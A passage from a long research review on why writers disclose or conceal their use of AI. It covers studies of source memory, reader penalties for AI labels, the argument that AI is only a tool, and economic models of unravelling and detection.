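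Some reasons are more practical. Students in *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of University Students' Willingness to Disclose AI Use* (2026) thought that a teacher who knew about the AI might check their assignment more carefully. Students of academic English in *Examining EAP Students' AI Disclosure Intention* (2026) had the same worry, even when AI had done little. In both studies, students were also unsure what their teachers allowed. Students who can't tell whether AI use counts as misconduct take a risk by admitting it, even if they think they did nothing wrong.

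Researchers who write for journals face a similar risk. Avi Staiman, the owner of the editing company, also trains researchers to use AI, and in The Scholarly Kitchen he lists the reasons they give him for not disclosing it. The main one is fear that editors or reviewers will hold it against them. Several people handle each paper, and any one of them who dislikes AI could recommend rejection. He adds that researchers tend to trust themselves, but not their peers, to use AI well, which is a little like the 10% and 70% for schoolwork.

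Staiman also gives reasons that don't involve fear. Journals differ over what authors must report and where, and following the more demanding rules can take hours of unrewarded work. Some authors know that publishers rarely check and take the chance. Staiman bases this on conversations and gives no counts, so it is unclear how much each reason contributes. Authors also have an obvious motive to tell him that the rules are confusing, because that sounds better than saying they expected to get away with it.

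When participants explained their answers to Fang, Wen and Lee, 285 referred to their personal values and standards, including whether any rule required disclosure. Only 102 mentioned how others might react. Several saw no benefit to the reader, and others thought AI was so common that nobody needed to be told. The counts include both readers and writers, and arguments both for and against disclosure, so they don't measure how many people keep quiet for each reason. They do suggest that people mention fear less when asked what a writer ought to do. People may therefore cite a principle for a choice they would actually make out of nervousness. Some writers have no wish to hide their use of AI but forget to mention it or believe it is only a tool.

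### Why some people tell

Fear of other people's opinion can also be a reason to disclose. Some participants in the same experiment thought a writer should disclose her use of AI because readers might notice it anyway, and her credibility would then suffer more than if she had told them. Others said that honesty builds trust, or simply that people should admit to using AI.

Many professional writers say they would disclose their use of AI. Ivanova, Fedorova and Artemova (2025), in *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI*, surveyed 301 freelancers who write for Toloka, a platform that supplies text for training AI systems. Without a formal policy, 64% said they would disclose their AI use. They were answering on the platform that gives them work, which may have encouraged them to say so.

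Writers who felt that AI threatened their jobs said they disclosed slightly more often (a correlation of 0.15), and those who claimed full authorship of AI-assisted work said they disclosed slightly less often (−0.19). Both links are weak, but the first suggests that fear of losing work to AI, which is different from fear of what people will think, apparently doesn't make writers hide their use of it.

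Few researchers have asked people who disclosed why they did it. The closest study, *On Developers' Self-Declaration of AI-Generated Code* (Kashif et al., 2025), surveyed 111 software developers in autumn 2024 about their reasons for and against declaring code that AI had written. Some developers wanted to be open with clients and teammates, and others wanted to be able to find the AI's code later to review it or trace a fault.

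Kashif and colleagues also collected 613 pieces of code that developers had publicly marked as AI-generated. In 18% of them, the developer commented on the quality of the code, and one warned that it was a quick solution that needed refinement. Such notes help whoever works on the code next know where to look for mistakes. They may also protect the developer from blame, since others were warned. Bloggers gain much less from disclosing AI use because their readers never have to repair their posts.

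## How much silence comes from forgetting, or from thinking the help does not count?

Forgetting probably explains little non-disclosure, and the belief that the help doesn't count probably explains more, though nobody has measured either. People often forget which of their ideas came from a chatbot, but they are less likely to forget that they used one, and a simple disclosure only requires remembering that. Many writers think grammar correction is too minor to mention, and most readers seem to agree. People disagree about whether writers should disclose that AI rewrote or drafted their text.

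### Forgetting whose idea it was

Source memory, the ability to remember where an idea came from, can fail even when people remember the idea itself well. Someone may retell a joke perfectly but be wrong about who told it to them. Psychologists think people work out a memory's source from details such as where they were or how hard they had to think, rather than storing a label with each memory. When those details are faint, people rely on how familiar the idea feels. One possible result is cryptomnesia, in which people mistake an idea they once heard for a new one of their own. *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* reports three experiments, none involving AI, in which people's susceptibility depended on how similar the sources were, whether something distracted them, and the setting in which they tried to remember.

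In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested how well people remember whether work came from them or from a chatbot. The 184 participants, adults in the United Kingdom and the United States, entered five ideas of one to three words for solving each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans. They used a chatbot for half of the problems and worked alone on the rest. They then expanded each of their 40 ideas into a sentence, again alternating between using the chatbot and working alone. When using the chatbot, they could only paste in its text and delete parts of it, and when working alone they couldn't paste anything.

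About six days later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. They hadn't known that their memory would be tested. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether the idea had been their own or had come with AI support, then did the same for the wording. The table shows the study's estimates of how often they were right.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
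|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Participants did worst when they had put the chatbot's idea into their own words. They claimed the idea as their own about 62% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random. In studies without AI, psychologists have similarly found that people who work on improving someone else's idea are more likely to claim it later.

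Participants were nearly as confident about these answers (80 out of 100) as about the work they had done alone (85), and no more confident when right than when wrong. A writer who honestly tried to remember whether an idea was hers would get little warning if she was wrong.

The figures also give a rough estimate of how often participants would have left AI out altogether. When they had reworded a chatbot's idea, they were wrong about who had the idea 62% of the time and right about who wrote the sentence 79% of the time. Those add up to 141%, so in at least 41% of cases they must have remembered both the idea and the sentence as their own. When the chatbot had written the sentence, they remembered both as their own in at most 20% of cases.

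Some of these errors may come from guessing by style. Participants saw only the sentence on the screen, and 58% said that features such as tone or grammar could help them tell where a text had come from. Someone who recognised her own phrasing could easily have assumed that the idea was hers too. If participants had always attributed the idea to the source of the sentence, they would have been right about the idea only about 20% of the time in both mixed cases. They did better than that, so they remembered something, but their errors tended to follow that pattern. The researchers reply that people identify AI text by its style only 50% to 55% of the time, far below the 80% to 90% for sentences here. But those detection studies used other people's writing, and recognising one's own is probably easier.

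The experiment is a harder test than most writers face. Participants had to sort 40 similar sentences on subjects someone else had chosen, half of them made with a chatbot, without looking at the chat. The blogger only needs to remember whether she used a chatbot for one post about the library, which she publishes soon after writing it. Because the notes were hers and the chatbot drafted the sentences, her more likely mistake would be to credit it with some of her own points. Forgetting should matter more for a dissertation written over several years, or when a journal asks authors about AI use months after they finished a draft. Forgetting also affects attribution more than disclosure, because a writer can remember that she used AI and still be wrong about what it contributed.

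### Claiming more than one's share

Writers can also misremember in their own favor. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), which looks for human biases in language models, defines self-serving bias as the tendency to credit successes to oneself and blame failures on something else. A writer with this bias would claim more of a good text than she had produced, and might remember the chatbot's part better if the text was poorly received.

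Nobody seems to have tested directly whether people who write with AI misremember its help in order to take credit. An experiment could tell writers at random that readers had liked or disliked their text, then ask how much of it the AI had written. Zindulka and colleagues didn't run that experiment, but their results don't suggest simple vanity. They estimate that participants who couldn't remember a source guessed "my own" 57% of the time for ideas, but "with AI" 60% of the time for sentences. Someone trying to take credit would claim both. The researchers suggest that people take a bare idea for their own thought and a fluent sentence for a chatbot's.

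People may also claim the work because they don't see AI as something that can be responsible for it. In experiments on teamwork rather than writing, people paired with an AI took more responsibility than people paired with a human, even when that could mean accepting blame (*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, 2026). Seeing the AI as having little autonomy explained the difference, while a threat to their self-worth did not.

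Writers can misjudge the AI's part without any bias in their own favour, because some of its influence is hard to see. A student may type every word of an essay whose thesis a chatbot proposed. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) built a system that traces each requirement for a piece of work back through the conversation. Across 638 logged chats, people set most of the direction, but in the 293 chats about writing, the AI supplied about a third of the detailed requirements. When ten users saw such an analysis of their own chats, their ratings of who had contributed what moved by nearly two points on a five-point scale. Ten people are too few to show how common such misjudgements are.

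### The view that AI is only a tool

Other writers remember what the chatbot did but see no reason to mention it. Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues (2025) make the most careful case for this view in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*. Some of them had earlier argued for mandatory disclosure. They now think researchers should be free to decide whether to disclose, but only for help with the grammar, style and readability of existing text.

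They point out that scientists have never acknowledged dictionaries, thesauruses or word processors, although hardly anyone could write a paper without them. They compare these tools to the post office, which nobody thanks even when a study depends on it to collect samples by mail. They expect that as AI becomes a standard part of programs like Microsoft Word, its help will also seem too ordinary to need credit. Recording every tool behind every sentence would also interrupt the writing.

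In the opinion piece *AI disclosure?*, Webb-Davies (2025), an AI consultant at the University of Oxford, argues that whoever puts their name to a text is responsible for it, however they produced it, so readers already know whom to hold to account. She also notes that authors keep their authorship when someone translates their work, and thinks that using AI to change the form of a text while keeping the author's ideas is not so different. But publishers commonly name a book's translator, which weakens the comparison.

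One objection is that a chatbot does far more than a dictionary. Hosseini and colleagues accept this, but answer that publishers can't enforce a disclosure rule because they can't reliably detect AI text. That is a reason for a journal not to have a rule, but it doesn't settle whether an honest author should mention the help.

Their case also depends on separating revising from generating. They believe this is possible because an AI does what its user requests. But Zindulka and colleagues observe that a chatbot asked to proofread may also suggest changes to the ideas. A writer who accepts those suggestions has received more than the proofreading she asked for.

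### What readers use a disclosure for

The reply to the tool argument is that disclosure is more about giving readers information they can use to judge the text or its writer than about what anyone owes the AI.

Sometimes readers want to judge a text's accuracy. *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, Seghers and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first round of an international consultation among researchers. The participants broadly agreed that using AI should carry no stigma in itself, but that a disclosure should let another expert judge whether the AI could have made the work less reliable. Hosseini and colleagues object that only a very detailed statement, naming the prompt and the sentences affected, could do this, and that most authors will write one vague line instead. They are right about the vague line, but a short note can still be useful if it tells readers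 what was checked. "I checked the dates against the council's minutes" would help readers of the library post more than a list of prompts.

In other cases, the text is evidence about the writer. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) uses the term "mental proof" for actions that show others what someone knows, values or intends. A good apology shows that the writer understands what went wrong, because it is hard to describe the harm accurately without understanding it. It also shows that the writer cares enough to make an effort.

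Suppose, with invented numbers, that anyone who has hurt a friend would spend up to 25 minutes on an apology to be forgiven. Someone who has already thought about what he did can write a detailed apology in 20 minutes, so he writes one. Someone who hasn't would need an hour, because he would have to work out what he did wrong, so he doesn't write one. The friend can therefore infer from a detailed apology that the writer had thought about what he did. If a chatbot lets either of them produce the letter in two minutes, both will send one, and the friend can no longer infer this. If AI only halved the work, the times would be 10 and 30 minutes. The careless person still wouldn't write a letter, so the friend could still make the inference.

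Light help should therefore do little harm, and an experiment on apologies by Glikson and Asscher supports this. According to Wojtowicz and DeDeo, people found an apology less sincere and were less likely to forgive when its writer had used AI heavily, but corrections to spelling and grammar had no such effect. In another experiment, 77 of the 103 reader comments that mentioned a lack of human effort came from readers who had learned that AI wrote at least half of the text (*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, 2025).

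The tool argument is therefore convincing for corrections in almost any kind of text, even an apology. It also works fairly well for an article or manual drafted by AI, as long as the person who signs it has checked the content, since readers mainly need it to be right. It works badly for a condolence letter, personal statement or student essay composed by AI, because the reader would draw a false conclusion about the writer even if every sentence were true. Fiction is harder to place, since some readers want only a good story and others value it as a particular person's work.

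People don't clearly sort texts this way when researchers ask them, since neither the text's purpose nor the writer's effort detectably changed the answers in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*

### Which uses people think need a mention

The computer scientists surveyed by Mohapatra and Pruthi came close to the tool argument, since they saw less need to disclose editing or a suggested outline than drafting. They saw even more need to disclose translating a paper, rating it 3.31 out of 5, and the researchers suggest that this is because translation can introduce subtle errors. News readers may see translation differently. According to MediaPost, 53% of people in the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey were comfortable with AI translating news, almost the same as the 55% for spelling and grammar. But people who are comfortable with a use may still want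 to know about it.

When computer science researchers disclose AI help, they mostly report editing, which their peers think least needs disclosure. Mohapatra and Pruthi used a language model to search papers from two AI conferences for disclosures. It found them in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, which encouraged a separate disclosure section, and in 40% of those accepted at EMNLP 2025. These rates are far higher than those at journals. Of the statements, 96.5% at ICLR and 81.4% at EMNLP mentioned editing the paper, and about 2% at each mentioned translation.

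Editing may be the most common use of AI, but authors may also describe larger help as editing because editing sounds harmless. Some participants in the study by Ahmetoglu and colleagues worried that a phrase such as "used to improve grammar" could hide much more. At ICLR, 95 submissions contained an identical statement that AI had only polished the language, and an AI detector classified that statement as AI-generated.

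Researchers' own reports suggest that many don't count small uses. *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge* (Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl, 2026) describes a survey of more than 1,000 researchers for the publisher Springer Nature. In medicine, 70% said they always disclosed their AI use and 9% said they never did. Yet at the cancer journals, fewer than a quarter of authors who used AI had declared it. The two groups are different, and some respondents surely overstated how often they disclose. But a doctor who doesn't think of polishing her English as "using AI" could truthfully answer "always" and still leave the box on the submission form unticked. Mohapatra and Pruthi also cite a survey of 777 researchers which found that people may not disclose because they judge their own use appropriate or see AI as normal.

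People who avoid AI rarely distinguish between text it generated and text it helped write. Bernoff found that 97% of professional writers who didn't use AI wanted labels on AI-generated text, and only slightly fewer wanted them on text written with AI's help. Many advanced users would accept a writer's decision that her AI use was too minor to mention, but almost no non-users would.

### When the AI is part of the software

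It is easier to remember opening a chatbot than accepting a suggestion from a program that was already open. Email services offer to finish a sentence or draft a reply, and word processors offer to rewrite a paragraph. Bernoff asks whether a writer must say she used AI if Grammarly, a writing checker that now includes AI features, flags a repetitive passage and she fixes it herself.

Few people would say yes, because she did the rewriting. The answer is less clear if she clicks a button and the program rewrites the passage for her, and less clear still if she does this forty times in one article. Each change may be as small as a corrected comma, but together they could replace much of her wording without her ever deciding to let AI write. Suggestions inside the document also leave few of the details that people use to remember a source, so this is where writers are most likely both to forget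 the help and to think it too small to count. Zindulka and colleagues tested a chatbot in a separate panel, and they don't know whether people would remember suggestions within the text better or worse.

Disclosure rules mostly try to set what must be declared by the kind of change AI makes. The policy of the journal *Nature*, which Hosseini and colleagues quote, exempts "AI assisted copy editing", including changes to wording, style and tone, but not "generative editorial work". A button labelled "make this clearer" could do either, depending on the paragraph. In the study by Ahmetoglu and colleagues, participants often wouldn't have thought of declaring language corrections, but one recognised that asking AI for a punchier title went further than correcting language.

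The consultation that Weaver and colleagues describe also hasn't settled when disclosure becomes necessary. Its organisers discussed the question at a conference in May 2026 and planned to refine a draft "Vancouver Standard" between late 2026 and early 2027.

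## Are writers right to fear disclosure?

Writers who expect readers to think less of them for using AI are usually right, though the loss is often modest. In experiments that keep a text the same and change only what readers hear about it, people who learn that AI helped tend to rate the text slightly lower and trust its writer noticeably less. The effect can shrink or disappear when the AI only edited or when the task clearly suits AI. Trust falls furthest when someone else reveals the AI use, but writers who are never exposed avoid the loss, so whether a writer benefits from staying silent depends mostly on the chance of being found out.

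### The same text with a different label

In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) came close to testing the choice writers face about whether to disclose. They paid 407 people to write a short essay or story. Some wrote alone, some had ChatGPT polish their draft, and some had ChatGPT write the draft and then directed its revisions. Another 786 people each rated six of these texts from 1 to 5 stars. The researchers told 406 of the raters how the writer had used ChatGPT, if at all. The other 380 read the texts without this information, as readers do when a writer doesn't disclose AI use.

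Raters who knew that ChatGPT had written the first draft gave lower marks to essays and stories (p < 0.001 for each). When ChatGPT had only edited the text, disclosure lowered marks for stories (p = 0.011) but had no significant effect on marks for essays.

The losses were fairly small. Raters who were confident in their own writing took off 0.32 of a star when they learned that ChatGPT had drafted an essay. Less confident raters took off 0.23, but the ranges of uncertainty overlap so much that the two groups may not differ. Raters who knew little about ChatGPT took off 0.39. Disclosure also made raters disagree more about the same AI-drafted essay (p = 0.004), so a writer's rating depends more on who reads the essay if she discloses.

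The texts ChatGPT drafted received higher marks than those people wrote alone, and Li and colleagues think their average may have stayed higher even after disclosure. But the writers chose their own method, so the difference can't confidently be credited to ChatGPT. If ChatGPT did raise the marks and some of the gain remained after disclosure, writers did better by using it openly than by not using it, and best by using it secretly.

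According to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran a much larger set of 16 experiments on creative writing, with 27,000 participants, between March 2023 and June 2024. They found that disclosing AI's part lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, which would take a story from 5 to about 4.7 on a seven-point scale.

In most of these experiments, everyone read a poem or story by ChatGPT. The researchers told some readers this and told the rest that a person had written it. They tried to eliminate the penalty by switching the narrator from first to third person and by replacing human characters with animals, aliens or robots. They asked some readers to judge artistry and others quality and coherence. They also gave the AI a name and a gender, and had people read about AI's emotional abilities beforehand. A few of these changes seemed to matter once,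 but none did so reliably when the team tested them again.

The last experiment used five prize-winning short stories by human authors. Readers liked the stories less if they believed an AI had written them, and also if they believed a person had written them using an AI. The two drops were almost exactly the same size. That is discouraging for the person who wrote the library post, because an honest note would describe a collaboration.

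However, these experiments measure something slightly different from the penalty for disclosing. Their comparison group believed a person had written the text, but a writer who says nothing doesn't claim that.

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, included readers who saw no label. They chose 30 styles from *Exercises in Style*, Raymond Queneau's 1947 book that retells one incident on a bus in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Each of 556 people then saw five pairs, with one version by Queneau and one by GPT-4, and picked the version that matched the style better.

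| Labels on the two versions | Share of choices that went to GPT-4's version |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Swapped, so that GPT-4's version carried Queneau's name | 61.5% |

GPT-4's versions did 7.5 percentage points worse with correct labels and 6.2 points better with false ones. Queneau's fame may explain some of this, because the human label named him and his translator. Haverals and Martin found the same pattern when they repeated the test with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but the repeat used only AI models as judges.

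The 13 AI models that took the original test were harsher than people on writing labelled as AI. They picked GPT-4's version 29.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 64.1% when the labels were swapped. Writers may soon care about this, since companies use AI to screen job applications and grade essays. More reassuringly, *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that AI reviewers of research papers didn't penalise authors for disclosing AI assistance, although they all penalised a disclosure that AI had done all the work.

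For informative texts, the evidence is mixed. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment in which a random sample of UK adults thought an article less accurate if they saw it with an AI label, but the label had little other effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), policy messages were about equally persuasive whether they were labeled as written by AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or not labeled. People may doubt an article slightly more because of its label and still be persuaded by it.

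Studies of AI-written advice have found mixed results. In *Me vs. the machine?*, people judged the same ChatGPT-written advice to be less effective and less authentic when they knew its source. *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* reports that readers thought less of the AI as an author but no less of its advice.

A label may also affect what readers do next. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, showed public health slogans to 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people and credited them at random to an AI or a human professional. People who thought an AI had written the slogans were 13% less likely to contribute one of their own. If the same holds for blogs, slightly fewer readers might write to the council if the library post had an AI label.

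### What readers think of the writer

Disclosure seems to hurt people's opinion of the writer more than their opinion of the text. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

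Only some of these cases involve writing. The percentages also can't be compared directly with the 6.2% for stories, because a percentage fall depends on the scale and the initial ratings.

Schilke and Reimann found that trust still fell with softer disclosures, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed the AI's output. Li and colleagues found no significant penalty for essays that ChatGPT had only edited. The two findings may be compatible, because a reader may think an essay is just as good after the disclosure and still wonder what else its author uses AI for.

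In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann of the University of Arizona explain that people still expect human effort in writing and thinking, so work that AI took over seems less legitimate. A later study, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, attributes the loss of trust to impressions that the person works in an unusual way, is less committed and is less authentic.

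Trust fell even further when a third party revealed the AI use, for example after running a detector. Schilke and Reimann suggest that disclosure may therefore be the better policy. But their result compares people who disclose with people who are exposed, and leaves out those who stay silent and are never found out.

In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) ran four experiments, with 4,439 participants, on how people judge workers who use AI. People who imagined using AI expected their bosses and colleagues to find them lazier, less competent and easier to replace than if they had used an ordinary software tool. To test whether this fear was justified, according to PsyPost, the researchers had 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from a colleague, or no help. Readers judged the employees who had help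 from AI to be lazier, less competent and less diligent than those in either of the other groups, whatever the employees' age, gender or occupation.

Writers have a practical reason to credit human helpers more readily than AI, because thanking an editor seems less risky than thanking a chatbot for the same help.

Disclosure also hurts some people more than others. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, had reviewers assess identical computer code. Reviewers who believed an engineer had used AI rated that engineer's competence 9% lower, and the gap was larger for women and older workers.

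The kind of task also matters. According to the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, people criticised others for using AI on social tasks, partly because it suggested that the users cared less. They were much less critical of using it to write code or organise a schedule. People seem to anticipate this, since they most wanted to keep their own AI use quiet when writing personal messages.

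Most of these experiments asked people for their first impression of a stranger. Reif told PsyPost that the effect might be weaker when people know the person they are judging. A blogger's regular readers have read her earlier posts, so disclosing that she used a chatbot may change their opinion of her less than it would a new reader's.

### When disclosure costs nothing, or helps

Reif and colleagues did find a case without a penalty. In their last experiment, 1,006 people assessed job candidates for a manual task, such as writing notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. For the digital task, people rated candidates who regularly used AI as slightly better suited than those who didn't.

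The reaction also depends on whether the audience uses AI. In another of the experiments, 1,718 people chose between a candidate who used AI every day and one who never did, and their pay depended on how well the candidate performed. People who didn't use AI themselves tended to choose the non-user, while frequent users were more likely to choose the daily user. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even among people who used AI often, so familiarity may reduce the penalty without removing it.

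A short notice may also do less harm than a long one. In the small laboratory study by Prajod and colleagues, detailed disclosures lowered news readers' trust and made them less willing to subscribe. One-line disclosures did neither, though a study this small could easily have missed a slight effect.

The most favourable result for disclosure comes from Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*. They had 69 people, most with a doctorate or working towards one, rate the abstracts of machine-learning papers. Each abstract was the authors' original, a version a language model had edited, or one the model had written from the full paper. About half the participants knew which kind they were reading, and the others had to guess. The table shows the average trust, on a scale from −2 to +2.

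| Abstract | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the authors | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Edited by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by AI | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Trust in abstracts that AI had written entirely hardly changed when readers were told, rising from 0.51 to 0.54. Akpinar and colleagues write that trust was neutral when readers weren't told and positive when they were, even for these abstracts, but that contrast arises only because the second figure is statistically distinguishable from zero and the first isn't. Disclosure may have helped the edited abstracts, where trust rose by 0.55, but 69 people are too few to establish the size of the effect.

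The readers who had to guess also differed from ordinary readers, because the researchers had asked them how likely it was that an AI was involved. Mohapatra and Pruthi take the study to show that disclosure ends suspicion. That may be true of readers who are already wondering, and it would be a good reason to add a note to a text that sounds like a chatbot. But according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure lowered trust whether or not people already suspected AI use.

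### Why silence doesn't give writers away

An argument in economics suggests that staying quiet shouldn't work. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made it in 1981, in work on sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do.

Suppose inspectors have given every restaurant in a town a hygiene score from 0 to 100, spread evenly, and each owner can choose whether to put the certificate in the window. If nobody does, diners assume that each restaurant scored the average, 50. Every owner with more than 50 then gains by displaying the certificate. Diners then realise that the restaurants without one in the window scored 50 or less, and assume 25. Owners with scores between 25 and 50 now gain by displaying theirs, so the assumed score for the rest falls to 12.5, and so on. In the end, only the worst restaurant has nothing to gain. Economists call this unravelling. People with good news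 reveal it, so others take silence for bad news.

By this logic, writers who don't use AI would say so, readers would conclude that everyone else used it, and AI users would gain nothing by keeping quiet.

The argument works only if diners know that every owner has a certificate, and if the certificate is free to display and hard to fake. Anyone can write "I used no AI" for free, including someone who pasted in a whole AI draft. A chatbot user could prove her AI use by publishing the conversation, but that would count against her. Readers can believe a confession, because hardly anyone would gain by making a false one, but they have little reason to believe a denial. Unlabelled texts therefore remain a mixture of honest work and secret AI use.

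### An example with numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that readers value a text written without AI at 100, one whose writer disclosed AI help at 70, and one whose writer was caught hiding it at 40. Suppose also that 60% of writers use AI, and that readers know this figure but can't tell which writers do.

If no AI user discloses and nobody finds out, readers value each unlabelled text at the average of the mixture, 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 70 = 82. An AI user who doesn't disclose gets 82, compared with 70 for one who does.

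The extra 12 points come from the writers who didn't use AI, who each get 82 instead of 100. Among 100 writers, the 60 secret users gain 720 points in total, and the other 40 lose the same amount.

Now suppose that readers catch some share *d* of the secret users. The texts that remain unexposed then contain fewer AI-assisted ones, so sensible readers value them more highly:

value of an unexposed text = (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × (1 − *d*) × 70) / (0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − *d*))

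A secret user gets 40 with probability *d*, and this value otherwise.

| Share of secret users caught | Value of an unexposed text | Average for a secret user | For a writer who discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.0 | 82.0 | 70 |
| 10% | 82.8 | 78.5 | 70 |
| 20% | 83.6 | 74.9 | 70 |
| 33.3% | 85.0 | 70.0 | 70 |
| 50% | 87.1 | 63.6 | 70 |

Writers do equally well by staying silent or disclosing when readers catch a third of those who hide their AI use. If readers kept valuing unexposed texts at 82, that share would be slightly lower, at about 29%.

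If readers caught more than a third of secret AI users, some would start to disclose, but not all. Each one who discloses leaves fewer secret users among the unlabelled texts, which makes silence more valuable for the others. If readers caught 40%, disclosing and keeping quiet would be equally worthwhile when about 44% of AI users disclosed and 56% kept quiet. All of them would disclose only once readers caught 50%.

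The break-even point depends only on the ratio of the two penalties. It would still be a third if the penalties were 6 points for disclosure and 12 for exposure, instead of 30 and 60. If they were 6 and 60, disclosing would be the better choice once readers caught more than about 4% of cases. If the penalty for exposure were no larger than the penalty for disclosure, silence would never be the worse choice. So the finding that exposure damages trust more than confession matters more here than the exact size of either penalty.

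Most bloggers face far less than a one-in-three chance of exposure on a single post. Detectors now make few mistakes, but somebody has to suspect a post and check it. The risk grows with the number of posts. If each post has a 2% chance of being caught, a blogger who publishes fifty has a 64% chance of being caught at least once, and readers may then wonder about the others. Prominent writers face more scrutiny, as happened to a Harvard economist whose *Financial Times* essay drew attention in August 2026.

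### Formal models

Economists have begun to build models of this choice. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, includes one for teams of authors. (He discloses that Google's Gemini 4 Argon drafted the paper.) In his model, an author discloses when

*b* > (*s* / *n*) × (1 − *r*)

Here *b* is the personal burden on the author of withholding the truth, such as a bad conscience, *s* is the stigma of having used AI, *n* is the number of authors, and *r* is readers' estimate of the probability that a paper without a disclosure used AI.

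In the example, the stigma is 30 and *r* is 0.6, so a single author would disclose only if keeping quiet troubled her by more than 12 points, the same 12 she gained by silence above. With three authors the threshold is 4, because readers learn that someone on the team used AI but not who. If readers came to assume that 90% of papers without a disclosure used AI, the threshold for a single author would be only 3. As AI use becomes normal, authors lose less by disclosing, because staying silent protects them less.

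Fourie's data don't show authors sharing the blame in this way. In a collection of economics working papers, those with a disclosure had only marginally more authors than those without. When he compared papers by the same economist, teams of different sizes disclosed at about the same rate as single authors.

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model a platform such as YouTube, which can require creators to label AI content and penalise those it catches hiding it. Creators differ in how much their audiences mind AI content. Suppose the platform detects 60% of AI content, and creators caught hiding it lose a further 20% of their work's value but face no other penalty. Creators then disclose if their audience values labelled AI work at more than about 77% of its unlabelled value. The others hide their AI use or make the work themselves.

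Unlike the readers in the example, the model's viewers don't discount unlabelled work. With the example's penalties, that assumption would raise the break-even detection rate from a third to a half, because an undetected text would be worth 100. The model also assumes that creators who didn't use AI can always clear their names on appeal, at no cost. This leaves out the difficulty of proving that you didn't use AI, which is what stops unravelling, so the model probably makes detection look fairer than it is.

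Wu and colleagues conclude that a labelling rule benefits the platform only when AI is moderately good and saves a moderate amount of money. Creators as a group earn less under the rule. When AI content is very good, the platform does best by not penalizing creators who hide it.

### How readers interpret silence

Readers in these models work out what silence implies, but real readers may not. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes research in which, when only some items carried warnings about disputed content, people found the rest more credible, even after the researchers had explained how the labelling worked. If AI notices have the same effect, writers who disclose make the silent ones look better, which is the reverse of unravelling. However, Wu and colleagues cite a study of news labels in which unlabelled misinformation gained no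 credibility.

The same review describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles that people had written. Participants trusted a profile less when told that an AI had written it, but only if they believed they were seeing a mix of AI and human profiles. The stigma may therefore come partly from the contrast with people who did the work themselves, and it could fade if readers came to assume that everyone uses AI. Contrast can't be the whole explanation, though. In Li and colleagues' study, each rater saw six texts produced in the same way, and those told about ChatGPT still gave lower ratings to texts it had drafted.

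Some readers do suspect undisclosed AI use, but they often suspect the wrong writers. Participants in a study by Akpinar and colleagues guessed that AI had written or edited 18 of 32 entirely human-written abstracts, all from papers published before ChatGPT came out. They also took 20 of 33 entirely AI-written abstracts for human work. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes a similar situation on Amazon, where readers can suspect any book because nobody can verify how its author wrote it.

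### Would a certificate help?

Unravelling could begin if writers could reliably prove that they hadn't used AI, for example with a certificate from someone who had watched a recording of them writing. In the example, a writer who worked unaided gets 82 by keeping quiet and would get 100 with a certificate that everyone believed, so a certificate would be worth up to 18 points to her. If all such writers had one, readers would value uncertified texts at 70, and secret users would gain nothing by keeping quiet.

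If getting a certificate took between 18 and 30 points off a writer's total, whether she gained from it would depend on what other writers did. Suppose it took off 25. While nobody had a certificate, she would do better to keep her 82 than to get one and end up with 75. If everyone else who worked unaided had one, she would get only 70 without it, so she would do better to get one and have 75. Writers could therefore remain without certificates even though each of them would benefit from having one once certificates were common.

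A certificate based only on the writer's word would have the same weakness as the statement "I used no AI". One based on a recording would be harder to fake, but a writer could still copy out a chatbot's draft from her phone. A certificate might not help her much, either. In a study by Li and colleagues, raters who were told that a writer had worked without ChatGPT gave the text about the same marks as raters who were told nothing about how it was written.

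## What makes writers more likely to disclose?

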